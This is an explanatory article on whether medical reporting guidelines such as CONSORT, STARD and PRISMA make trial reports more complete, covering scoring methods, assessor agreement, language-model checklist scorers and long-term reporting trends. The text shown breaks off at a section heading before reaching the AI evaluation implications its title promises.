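# Do reporting guidelines make published studies more complete? The evidence from medicine and what it predicts for AI evaluation

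## What reporting guidelines are and how they are supposed to work

A reporting guideline is a published list of the information that a report of a given type of study should contain, usually with a checklist and a longer document that explains each entry. Medical researchers and journal editors began to write these lists in the 1990s because published studies often lacked details that readers needed to judge the work. CONSORT covers randomised trials, STARD covers studies of diagnostic tests, and PRISMA covers systematic reviews, which gather the existing research on a question. Many journals now refer authors to these lists, and some require a completed checklist with the manuscript.

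### What a trial report can leave out

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants by chance to groups that receive different treatments and then compare the results. Chance assignment should leave the groups alike in everything but the treatment, apart from random differences. This depends on two safeguards. The first is sequence generation, the method that produces the random order of assignments, such as a computer's random number generator. The second is allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment hidden from the people who enrol participants. Without it, a surgeon who knows that the next patient will get the new operation can wait to enrol someone who looks likely to do well.

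*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hernia surgery trial of the mid-1990s in which this safeguard failed. At first, surgeons in Britain and Ireland took assignments from numbered, sealed envelopes kept locally. The random sequence was sound, but among one surgeon's 26 patients, the median age was 33 in the group assigned to the new procedure and 69 in the control group. The new procedure probably needed a longer general anaesthetic, so surgeons had a reason to keep older and frailer patients away from it. Records showed that envelopes had been skipped or used out of order. The trial then moved to a central telephone line, which gave an assignment only after staff had entered the patient's details, and the same surgeon's groups had median ages of 63 and 65. The investigators also found suspicious imbalances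 for two other surgeons, and left all three surgeons' results out of the final analysis.

A reader of a journal article usually has none of these records. If the investigators write only that they randomised the patients, that sentence could describe either the envelope period or the telephone period. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which 78% and 85% of trial reports gave too little information to judge concealment. Some of those trials may have been careful. Researchers who inspected protocols, the plans that investigators write before a trial starts, have found proper concealment that the published article never mentioned.

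Early estimates of the bias caused by poor concealment were large. *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995) compared odds ratios (the odds of an outcome in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group) across 250 trials. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated them by 41%, and trials that reported concealment unclearly exaggerated them by 30%. The current estimate is much smaller. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) drew on 41 such studies and found a ratio of 0.92 between the odds ratios of poorly concealed and well concealed trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.97. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and lower values mean that poorly concealed trials made treatments look better. The average distortion is therefore probably modest, but a particular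 trial could still be severely distorted, and a doctor deciding about a treatment may have only one or two trials to go on.

People who appraise trials judge their risk of bias, which is how likely a trial's design or conduct is to distort its result. This is different from how fully the paper reports the trial.

### CONSORT, STARD and PRISMA

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) grew out of two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar. SORT prescribed a rigid format for articles, which failed in a pilot run with an editor and authors (Schulz, Altman and Moher, *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, 2010). CONSORT therefore lets authors put the information anywhere in the article, and its approach became a model for later guidelines. The EQUATOR Network, an international group that promotes good reporting, now catalogues more than 600 guidelines. Their developers typically work by consensus.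 For the latest revision of CONSORT, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues reviewed the literature for possible changes, had 317 methodologists, trial investigators, editors, patients and others rate those changes in a survey, and then discussed the results at a two-day meeting of 30 experts (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025).

Each entry on a checklist is called an item. The examples below paraphrase items from the current CONSORT, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) and *The PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist* (EQUATOR Network).

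| Guideline | Type of study | Versions | Items in current version | What authors must state, for example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Randomised trials | 1996, 2001, 2010, 2025 | 30 | How they determined the sample size; what mechanism concealed the assignments; how they defined and assessed harms |
| STARD | Diagnostic accuracy studies | 2003, 2015 | 30 | Whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series; whether the people reading the test knew the patient's true status; how they handled indeterminate results |
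| PRISMA | Systematic reviews | 2009, 2020 | 27 | The full search strategy for every database; which seemingly eligible studies they excluded, and why; which data and code are public |

Several technical terms in the CONSORT items recur throughout research on reporting. A sample size calculation sets in advance how many participants a trial needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a stated size. If a paper reports the assumptions behind the calculation, readers can check whether the trial reached its planned size. Harms are the unwanted effects of a treatment, and the number recorded depends heavily on whether investigators looked for them systematically or waited for patients to mention them. Allocation concealment hides the treatment assignment until the participant has entered the trial, and investigators can always arrange it. Blinding, which is easy to confuse with concealment,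 keeps participants, carers or assessors unaware of the treatment after assignment and is sometimes impossible, as in much of surgery.

A diagnostic accuracy study compares the test being evaluated (the index test) with the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition (the reference standard). Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. Both vary with the setting and the kind of patient enrolled, so a study whose comparison group consists only of healthy volunteers may be a poor guide to the test's performance in a clinic. This is why STARD includes an item on how participants came into the study.

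A systematic review uses explicit methods to find, select and appraise the studies that bear on a question. It may include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the studies' results into a single estimate. Without the full search strategy, nobody else can repeat the search or see what it was bound to miss.

The wording of an item matters a good deal. In the 2010 revision of CONSORT, Schulz and colleagues added the word "mechanism" to the concealment item because authors had been offering "imprecise, perhaps banal, assurances of concealment". They also split items that had several parts, since an author could give a page number for an item after reporting only part of it. Hopewell and colleagues reproduce model passages, including one with enough detail for a reader to assess. In it, the researchers describe lining the envelopes with foil against strong light, writing the patient's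 name and date of birth on each, and videotaping the sealed envelope so that a second researcher could check it later.

### How a list is supposed to change an article

After a group publishes a reporting guideline, journals are supposed to endorse it, and they may also enforce it. Authors are then supposed to read the guideline and revise their articles to follow it, so that readers have the information they need to judge the study. Authors can also adopt a guideline on their own, but developers have mostly relied on journals to bring guidelines to them.

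Publishing a guideline helps only people who know it exists and understand it. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?* (Harwood, Albury and colleagues, 2026) brought together 18 qualitative studies of researchers' experiences. Some researchers did not know what guidance existed, and others misread an item but believed they had followed it. For example, users of SQUIRE, a guideline for reporting quality improvement in health care, variously took "theory" to mean the mechanism by which an intervention should work, a management method, or a logic model. Few development groups had meaningfully tested their guidelines with users, which might have revealed such misunderstandings.

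Endorsement is a journal's stated support for a guideline, which can range from a line in its instructions to authors to a required checklist. Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert (2024), in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research*, cite a series of surveys in which the share of journals endorsing CONSORT rose from 22% in 2003 to 43% in 2014. *A cross-sectional study of the endorsement proportion of reporting guidelines*, which covers 1,039 Chinese medical journals, defines "active strong" endorsement as a requirement to submit a completed checklist or flow diagram. Of the 117 radiology journals in *The endorsement of general and artificial intelligence reporting guidelines in radiological journals*, 58% endorsed CONSORT, but only 23% did so at the "active strong" level. For STARD, the guideline closest to radiologists' own work, the figures were 50% and 8%.

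Enforcement goes further, in that the journal checks that the manuscript contains the items and imposes consequences if it does not. The EQUATOR Network proposes that editorial staff or peer reviewers confirm that authors have used the checklist. Anyone can quickly see that a checklist has been submitted, but checking that the page it cites describes a concealment mechanism takes someone who can recognize one, and such people have little time to give journals. One researcher quoted by Harwood and colleagues had never known an editor or reviewer to challenge a claim that a manuscript met every criterion of STROBE, the guideline for observational studies.

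Requiring a checklist does not ensure that authors read the guidance behind it. In the studies that Harwood and colleagues reviewed, some authors filled in the checklist without ever opening the explanatory document. Journals usually ask for the checklist at submission, when the study is over and the article is written. Authors who first saw it then tended to describe using it as a chore, while those who had used it since the planning stage described it as a habit. A checklist at submission also comes too late to recover details that nobody recorded during the study, such as who held the envelopes containing the treatment assignments.

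Authors who understand the guidance may still leave their text unchanged. Word limits discourage additions, and some authors reported that reviewers or editors had suggested cutting much of what they had included to satisfy a guideline. Others put the information in the checklist but not in the article. Some had not done what an item described and worried that saying so would make their study look worse. Schulz and colleagues foresaw a more serious problem, that authors would write what the guideline suggests instead of what they did. They advised editors and reviewers to compare manuscripts with protocols and trial registers.

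Adherence is the degree to which a report, or a set of reports, includes the items in the guideline. Completeness of reporting is the share of applicable items that a published report covers adequately.

Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, expect complete reporting to let readers assess whether the methods were appropriate, and to let health-care providers and policy makers decide whether the findings apply to their own setting. This assumes that readers have the time and training to use the information. A researcher quoted by Harwood and colleagues thought that even peer reviewers "do not know what to do with it".

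### Three questions about whether guidelines work

A claim that reporting guidelines work can mean that reports become more complete, that studies become better, or that readers make better decisions, and each of these needs its own evidence.

Researchers can test whether a guideline makes articles more complete by reading published articles and counting how many of the guideline's items each one reports. This is a form of meta-research, the study of published research and how it gets published. A persistent difficulty is separating the guideline's effect from the secular trend, the change over time that would have happened without it. For example, trial reports might have become more complete after 1996 anyway because statistical training improved.

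More complete reports do not necessarily mean better studies, because these guidelines do not prescribe methods. Schulz and colleagues state that CONSORT contains no recommendations for designing or conducting trials. They hoped it would improve trials indirectly, since investigators who know they will have to disclose a weak method have a reason to choose a stronger one. That incentive works only if investigators know the checklist before they begin and editors refuse vague accounts. Its effect is also hard to detect in published articles. If the share of trials reporting adequate concealment doubles, investigators may have begun to conceal assignments properly, or they may have begun to report what they were already doing. Counting reported items cannot distinguish between these explanations. A method can also be fully reported and still be unsound. For example, a full description of the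 hernia surgeons' envelopes would have satisfied the checklist.

To support the claim about decisions, a study would have to show that clinicians, or the panels that write treatment recommendations, make more accurate judgements with a complete report than with an incomplete one. A full description of the envelopes would have helped a reader who knew that locally held envelopes are easier to subvert than a central telephone line and therefore trusted the result less, but not a reader who went straight from the abstract to the conclusions.

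## How completeness is measured, and how the measure can mislead

To test whether a guideline has made articles more complete, researchers need to score each article. Guidelines are written as instructions for authors and don't include a scoring method, so researchers must turn each item into questions that an assessor can answer from the text, then decide how to combine the answers. Different choices at these two steps can double an article's score.

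### From an article to a percentage

In *Uniformity in measuring adherence to reporting guidelines*, Heus, Damen and colleagues present a scoring form for TRIPOD, the guideline for studies that develop or test models for predicting a patient's diagnosis or outcome. The form splits any item that asks for several things into separate elements. For example, it divides the item on study setting into the type of setting, the number of centres and their location. For each element, the assessor answers "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "referenced", which means the article refers readers to another publication for the information. An item generally counts as reported only if every element is marked "yes" or "not applicable". The article's score is the number of reported items divided by the number of applicable items, which is 30 for an article that develops a model and 36 for one that also tests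 it on other patients. The form for the successor guideline, TRIPOD+AI, is longer because de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues split its 37 items into 136 elements in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*.

The original form, *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, gives rules for many awkward cases. If an article doesn't make clear whether any data were missing, the assessor must answer no, even if none were missing. But if an article doesn't mention blinding, the assessor answers yes when the outcome clearly needs no interpretation, such as death from any cause.

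Other teams have scored items differently. Prager, Bowdridge and colleagues (2020), in *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, scored 74 studies of bedside ultrasound. They gave fractions of a point for parts of an item and counted "not applicable" as a yes. One part concerned the use of ultrasound contrast, "if applicable", and all 74 studies got credit for it, presumably because those that used no contrast got it automatically. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of trials of medical AI, required every component of an item, with one exception. The reviewers waived the guideline's requirement to specify the type of model in the title or abstract after a sample of articles showed that authors often left it out.

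### One paper, two scores

Suppose a trial report compares an exercise programme with usual care for knee pain, and assessors score it on ten items adapted from CONSORT. Under a strict rule, an item earns a point only if the paper covers all of it, and anything the paper doesn't mention counts as omitted. Under a lenient rule, partial reporting earns half a point, and an item is marked not applicable if it concerns an event that the paper doesn't mention and that may never have happened.

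| Item | What the invented paper contains | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | Full criteria | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions | The exercise programme in detail, nothing on usual care | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sample size | A target of 120 patients, without the assumptions behind it | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sequence generation | A computer-generated list in blocks of four | 1 | 1 |
| Allocation concealment | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
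| Blinding | Blinded outcome assessors, nothing on patients or therapists | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes to methods after the start | Nothing | 0 | Not applicable |
| Interim analyses | Nothing | 0 | Not applicable |
| Harms | The number of adverse events, but not how investigators looked for them | 0 | 0.5 |
| Funding | The funder and its role | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3 of 10 (30%)** | **5 of 8 (63%)** |

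Both rules are defensible. A reader cannot tell whether the paper's methods stayed the same or the authors failed to mention a change, which favours the strict rule. But most trials probably have no change to report, and under the strict rule they all lose marks for not saying so. The half-points account for more of the gap than the two dropped items. The paper would score 50% with half-points alone and 38% with only the two items dropped. If the assessors gave half-points and also counted "not applicable" as a yes, as Prager and colleagues did, it would score 70%.

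A difference between two groups of articles can still be informative if the assessors apply one rule to all of them, but the choice of rule affects how large the difference looks. Suppose authors respond to CONSORT by adding the words "allocation was concealed" without saying how. That would count as an improvement only under the lenient rule. Investigators in a randomised trial of GoodReports, a website that helps authors find the right guideline, scored manuscripts under two rules.

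Totals from different teams are much harder to compare, because readers seldom know which scoring rule produced them. *Methods and results of studies on reporting guideline adherence are poorly reported*, by Dal Santo, Rice and colleagues, examined 148 studies that had scored articles against CONSORT, PRISMA, STARD or STROBE. In 45% of them the assessors gave each item a yes or no, in 41% they used several levels, such as "partially reported", and 13% did not report how they classified items. Only 14 studies explained their scoring in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

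### Equal points for unequal items

A total also gives every item equal weight. If the knee trial report had described allocation concealment and left out the funding, its score would have been the same under either rule, but readers would have learned something quite different about whether to trust the result.

Prager and colleagues scored 74 ultrasound studies on STARD's 30 items, each worth one point. All 74 earned the full point for describing the scientific background. The item on blinding had four parts, so a study earned about a quarter of a point for stating whether the person reading the scan already knew the patient's true diagnosis, and only 57% stated it. Only 28% explained how they had handled indeterminate results. The average score of 19.7 out of 30 doesn't show that studies nearly always included the introductory material but often left out what a reader needs to detect bias.

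Assessors could give important items more weight, but which items are important depends on the study. Blinding of outcome assessors matters a great deal when the outcome is a pain score and very little when it is death. Reporting results for each item avoids this problem because readers can look at the items that matter for their own question. Readers can do more analysis if they also have each article's scores, but only a third of the studies examined by Dal Santo and colleagues reported these completely.

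### Agreement between assessors

In about three quarters of those 148 studies, at least two people scored the articles independently. Scorers usually settle disagreements by discussion, but how often they disagreed beforehand indicates how much a score depends on who gave it.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of judgements on which two assessors gave the same answer. It can be high by chance. Two people who answer yes to almost everything will agree most of the time without reading the articles. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

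κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each assessor uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when the assessors always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

A low kappa can mean that assessors are unreliable, or only that almost all articles report the item, so it is hard to interpret without the percentage agreement beside it. Suppose two assessors judge whether each of 100 articles reports allocation concealment. Both answer yes for 40 articles and no for another 40. They disagree about the other 20, with each assessor answering yes for 10 of them. Each has answered yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. They then judge the same articles on eligibility criteria,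 which nearly every trial reports. Both answer yes for 80 articles, and they disagree about the other 20 in the same way as before. Percentage agreement is still 80%, but each assessor has now answered yes 90% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11.

Prager and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.54 after training their assessors on two articles. Practice and a written guide seem to help. In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-TM* (Jiang, Vorland and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated trial protocols and reports in stages, resolving disagreements between them, and their agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on a measure similar to kappa. Much the same team reached a kappa of 0.94 in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial Publications* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues), when they used 119 specific questions with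 fixed answers. Heus and colleagues found that items with the words "if relevant" or "if applicable" were the hardest to score, because the assessor must first decide whether the item applies.

Kappa measures whether assessors agree, not whether they are correct. If two assessors both mistake a description of sequence generation for one of allocation concealment, their error counts as agreement.

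Assessors may also share a bias. An assessor who works from a published article can usually see the journal and the year. Expecting articles in prestigious journals to be better, or articles published after a guideline to be more complete, can influence the score in doubtful cases. Adding a second assessor does little to correct this if both see the same title page. *Evolution of poor reporting and inadequate methods over time* (Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges this risk in its own data, which came from reviewers for Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. The reviewers might have given better ratings to trials in journals with high impact factors, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal. That would bias comparisons between journals, which also differ in many other ways. Researchers can remove journal names and dates before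 scoring, although a mention of CONSORT in the text would still suggest that the article was published after the guideline.

### Two figures for allocation concealment

The choice of measure matters a good deal for allocation concealment, the item that readers of trials most often find missing. Cochrane reviewers rate each trial's risk of bias on this item as low, high or unclear, and "unclear" means they had too little information to decide. Dechartres and colleagues used the "unclear" rating as a stand-in for poor reporting. Among trials published in 2011–14, reviewers rated 44.6% unclear, so they had enough information to judge the other 55.4%.

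Kilicoglu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Methodology reporting improved over time in 176,469 randomized controlled trials*, used a classifier that labels each sentence with the CONSORT items it reports. The classifier found that only 19.3% of trials published in 2010–2018 reported allocation concealment. This is 36 percentage points below the other figure, which covers roughly the same years. The difference in years should have narrowed the gap, because reporting was improving and the classifier's period runs later.

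The two figures differ partly because the classifier searched for a sentence about concealment, whereas Cochrane reviewers judged the risk of bias. A reviewer can rate a trial at high risk because staff assigned patients by alternate days, even if the article never mentions concealment. But this explains little of the gap, because reviewers rated only 6.4% of the 2011–14 trials at high risk, and without those trials the Cochrane figure would still be 49%.

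Reviewers also had more information than the classifier, which had only the article, because some wrote to the investigators when an article was unclear. A trial could then get a low-risk rating based on an email, while the classifier recorded nothing because the information was missing from the article. Dechartres and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

The trials also differed. Cochrane reviewers may exclude trials with poor methods, and their reviews do not cover all of medicine. Dechartres and colleagues found that the proportion of unclear ratings ranged from 38.0% in journals with an impact factor of at least 10 to 73.4% in journals with none, so a broader collection with more obscure journals would have more unclear ratings. But going by the ratings for all years combined, reviewers could have judged about 27% of the trials even if every one had appeared in a journal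 without an impact factor. That is still above 19.3%, so the mix of journals probably cannot explain the whole difference.

The classifier's own errors could explain much of the rest. *Text classification models for assessing the completeness of randomized controlled trial publications* tested a later classifier from the same team, trained on 50 articles that contained few sentences about concealment. For such sentences, its F1 score was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds). A classifier with low recall will make reporting look worse than it is. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 40% of articles describe concealment, and that a classifier detects 45% of those and wrongly credits 2% of the others. It would report 0.45 × 40% + 0.02 × 60%,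 or about 19%. A classifier therefore doesn't have to be extremely inaccurate to produce a large undercount.

Cochrane ratings contain errors too. When two reviews had rated the same trial, they agreed on allocation concealment 75% of the time. If the ratings in both reviews had the same mix as in the whole dataset, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54. Across the items compared, most disagreements were between "low" and "unclear". For concealment, this means the reviewers differed about whether they had enough information. Such disagreement makes the rating of any one trial uncertain, but would not by itself produce a 36-point gap.

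Human assessors who apply the CONSORT item to the article alone tend to get figures between the classifier's and Cochrane's. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions in mild cognitive impairment* found concealment described in 33.3% of 75 trials. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), experts judged the reporting of concealment inadequate in 62.0% of 150 trials from 2020–2025, so it was adequate in at most 38%. Both samples are small, and neither covers the same years as the larger studies. Still, they suggest that the classifier missed many descriptions and that the Cochrane figure overstates how often articles themselves describe concealment. The true share for the 2010s may be around a third.

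### Language models as assessors

Scoring by hand is slow, and large language models might let journals check every manuscript. He and colleagues tested 16 of them, including GPT-5, against the expert judgements on those 150 trials. Two methodologists assessed each article on 37 CONSORT items, and a third settled their disagreements. The experts classed about 70% of the items as adequately reported, 15% as missing or inadequate and 15% as not applicable.

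The best F1 score for adequately reported items was 0.887, but a program that labelled every item "reported" would score 0.82. For missing or inadequate items, the best score was 0.385, which a model would get if 38.5% of its flags were correct and it found 38.5% of the real omissions. The models were therefore worse at finding omissions, which is what an editor mainly uses a checklist for.

Some of the errors were misreadings, such as citing a description of sequence generation as evidence of allocation concealment. The format of the test may also have contributed. He and colleagues asked each model to list only the items missing or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as "reported". They also left out the articles' tables and figures.

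The most frequent error occurred when an article did not mention changes to its methods. The models tended to answer "not applicable", while the experts had classed the item as an omission. In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, by Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o-mini classed such items as unreported, and the reviewers marked this as a mistake because the event might never have happened. The study dropped four such items from its analysis. The same answer would have been correct in one study and wrong in the other, for the same reason that the invented knee trial can score 30% or 63%.

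Srinivasan and colleagues, who asked about one item at a time and had the model give its reasoning, got better results than He and colleagues. On 50 articles that experts had annotated, the model's precision was 0.97 and its recall 0.77, so it was seldom wrong when it marked an item as present, but it missed nearly a quarter of the items that were present. They then ran it on 21,041 trials from 1966 to 2024, where it found allocation concealment reported in 16.1%. Given the model's recall, that figure is probably too low. Reviewers who checked its decisions on 70 of these articles judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. However, the reviewers could see the model's answers, which may have made them more inclined to agree than if they had scored the articles from scratch.

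Accuracy can also mislead when undecided items are left out of the denominator. *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo) tested three chatbots on 50 trial manuscripts as submitted to *The BMJ*, and compared their completed checklists with one expert's. Accuracy was 65% for ChatGPT and 93% for both Gemini and Claude, but this excluded the 12% of items on which Gemini gave no decision and the 20% on which Claude gave none. If those items count as failures, accuracy falls to 82% for Gemini and 74% for Claude. Sensitivity (recall) was 98% for Gemini and 56% for Claude. The figures imply that about 15% of the items were positives, so "positive" probably meant that the item was missing from the manuscript. If so, Gemini found nearly all the omissions on which it gave a decision, a far better result than any model achieved in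 the test by He and colleagues. Asking for a complete table, with the supporting text quoted beside each item, may work better than asking for a list of exceptions.

A program's score is also easier to interpret alongside the score it could get without reading the article. Jiang, Ying and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.856 for GPT-4o on their 119 questions, but always giving the most common answer to each question scored 0.764. The best combination of model and prompt in Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, reached 85% accuracy on abstracts alone. Always answering "no" would have been 70% accurate on the larger of their two main sets of abstracts.

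These error rates come from systems of 2025 and earlier. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the rates may well overstate the errors of current ones. A test of a newer model would be most useful to editors if it reported errors on omissions separately and set in advance how to score items that a paper doesn't mention.

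## Trends in trial reports since CONSORT

Reports of randomised trials have become more complete since the 1990s. Researchers using different samples and scoring methods agree on this, though they disagree about how complete the reports are. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement CONSORT caused.

### Trial reports from December 2000 and December 2006

*The quality of reports of randomised trials in 2000 and 2006* (Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) compared 519 trial reports published in December 2000 with 616 published in December 2006. It aimed to cover every trial report from those two months in PubMed, the main public index of medical articles. The 2006 reports came from 316 journals, so a few leading journals could not dominate the result. The comparison spans CONSORT's first revision, in 2001, but has no data from before CONSORT existed.

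| What the article states | December 2000 | December 2006 | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 45% | 53% | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.33) |
| Sample size calculation | 27% | 45% | 1.66 (1.40 to 1.95) |
| Method of sequence generation | 21% | 34% | 1.62 (1.32 to 1.97) |
| Method of allocation concealment | 18% | 25% | 1.40 (1.11 to 1.76) |
| Who was blinded | about 29% | 26% | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.10) |

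The risk ratio is the share of articles with the information in 2006 divided by the share in 2000. *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration* (Moher, Hopewell and colleagues, 2010) gives the percentages for 2000, except the one for blinding, which is calculated from the reported difference of three percentage points.

Ratios can make small gains look large. The ratio of 1.40 for allocation concealment represents a gain of seven percentage points in six years, and at that pace every trial would report concealment by about 2070. *Methodological reporting of randomized controlled trials in major hepato-gastroenterology journals* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2011) compared trials from 1998 and 2008 in five journals and found much higher ratios, 5.70 for sequence generation and 4.08 for concealment. Since no share can exceed 100%, a ratio of 5.70 means that at most 18% of the 1998 articles described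 sequence generation.

Some of the scoring in the PubMed comparison was lenient. Assessors gave credit for a sample size calculation if the article stated that the investigators had done one, but the CONSORT item requires an explanation of how they determined the sample size. So the share of articles that met the item in 2006 was probably below 45%.

The lack of progress on blinding may partly reflect a change in the mix of trials. Drug trials fell from 76% of trials to 58%, while trials of surgery and other procedures rose from 10% to 21%. Surgeons can't be blinded to the operation they perform, and an article that described an open trial was not counted as stating who was blinded. But many articles on blinded trials were also vague. Of the 362 articles in 2006 that mentioned blinding, 202 used only a term such as "double blind". Moher and colleagues cite a survey in which the investigators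 of 200 "double blind" trials had blinded 18 different combinations of people.

Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that different teams scored the two sets of articles, and that only one person scored most of the 2006 articles. They also searched for the 2006 articles after about three months, whereas the earlier team waited about nineteen months for PubMed to index the articles from 2000. If journals that PubMed indexes slowly also publish less complete reports, the 2006 figures are a little too high.

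### Five decades of trials

Kilicoglu and colleagues applied the sentence classifier discussed earlier to 176,469 trials published between 1966 and 2018. From 1966–1990 to 2010–2018, the share of articles describing sequence generation rose from 10.8% to 41.8%, and the share describing allocation concealment rose from 5.1% to 19.3%. The share describing the interventions rose less, from 79.1% to 87.5%, because it was already high.

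A classifier that misses many descriptions can also understate a trend. With the invented error rates used earlier, a measured rise from 5.1% to 19.3% would correspond to a true rise from about 7% to 40%. The error rates may have changed over time, for example if authors in the 1970s described concealment in words that the classifier didn't recognise.

The number of items an article reported was only weakly correlated with its journal's impact factor. The correlation was 0.16, so impact factor accounted for less than 3% of the variation between articles.

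Srinivasan and colleagues used a language model to score trials on nearly the whole CONSORT checklist and also found a steady rise. The average share of items reported was 27.3% for 1966–1990, 33.9% for the 1990s and 57.0% for 2010–2024. The increase they give for the last period implies about 45% for the 2000s. Their sample contained only open-access articles, which may not be typical.

### Why a rising line does not show that CONSORT caused the rise

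To, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined 284 trials from prominent journals in 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010 for *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time*. Adequate reporting of allocation concealment became more common, and they thought the improvements were likely due to international efforts such as CONSORT. Srinivasan and colleagues note that much of the gain in their data coincides with the CONSORT versions of 1996, 2001 and 2010. However, the three versions span fifteen years and the periods compared are a decade or longer, so any steady rise would coincide with them.

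Several changes other than CONSORT could have made reports more complete. One is trial registration, in which investigators enter a trial in a public database, ideally before it begins. They have to write down details such as the primary outcome and planned sample size, which they can later copy into the article. Leading medical editors made registration a condition of publication in 2004. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021), which used a collection almost identical to Kilicoglu's, found registration numbers in 0.4% of articles from 1990–1995 and 46.7% from 2010–2018. But registration cannot explain much of the improvement between 2000 and 2006, because only 9% of the December 2006 articles gave registration details.

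Research teams also grew. Vinkers and colleagues found that the average number of authors rose from 5.2 to 7.8 over the same periods, and the number of institutions from 3.2 to 4.8. A larger team is more likely to include a statistician who knows to report how the random sequence was produced, although we can't tell from the number of authors whether a team had one. Better training in trial methods would also improve reporting, even by authors who had never seen the checklist.

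Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues counted information in online appendices when they scored the 2006 articles. Authors may have reported some of that information only because online supplements gave them more room than print.

Most articles do not mention CONSORT. Vinkers and colleagues found the name in 1% of articles from 1990–1995, where it was probably the ordinary word "consort", and in 19.5% from 2010–2018. In Kilicoglu's nearly identical collection, 41.8% of articles from the later period described sequence generation, so at least 22% did so without mentioning CONSORT. Some of these articles may still have followed it. CONSORT may also have contributed to rival causes such as training and registration, since teachers can use it in courses on trial methods and its 2010 version lists the registration number as an item to report. Adjusting statistically for training or registration could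 therefore remove part of CONSORT's effect.

Comparing two guidelines in the same articles can narrow down the causes. In *A Systematic Evaluation of the Impact of STRICTA and CONSORT Recommendations*, Prady, Richmond and colleagues (2008) scored 90 acupuncture trials from 1994–95, 1999–2000 and 2004–05. They used eight questions based on CONSORT and a longer list based on STRICTA, a 2001–02 guideline for reporting details of the acupuncture itself, such as needle depth. Reporting of the CONSORT items improved from each period to the next. Reporting of the STRICTA items went from 49.4% before that guideline to 53.4% after it, a difference of 4.0 percentage points (confidence interval −0.2 to 8.2).

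If authors had only gained more space, reporting should have improved on both lists. The contrast suggests a cause specific to trial methods, but that could be statistical training as easily as CONSORT. STRICTA also had little chance to improve reporting, because only 3 of the 45 articles initially sampled from 2004–05 came from journals that had adopted it.

### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series deals with the secular trend more directly. Researchers measure an outcome many times before and after an intervention, estimate the trend before it, and project that trend forward to predict what would have happened otherwise. They then test whether the outcome departed from the projection. A common form of the model is:

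*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *t*₀)*D*ₜ + εₜ

*Y*ₜ is the outcome in month *t*, such as the average number of items reported, and *t*₀ is the month when the intervention begins. *D*ₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. β₀ is the level at the start of the series and β₁ is the monthly change before the intervention, so β₀ + β₁*t* is the projection. β₂ is the level change, a sudden jump when the intervention begins. β₃ is the slope change, the later monthly change minus the earlier one. εₜ is the variation the model doesn't explain. The estimated effect in any later month is β₂ + β₃(*t* − *t*₀).

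A level change is the more persuasive sign of an effect, because other causes, such as training and larger teams, work gradually and should not produce a jump in a particular month. But the method needs a fairly clear starting date, which CONSORT as a whole doesn't have. The surveys cited by Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert show that journals endorsed it gradually, so any effect would have been spread over many years.

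### CONSORT for Abstracts in five journals

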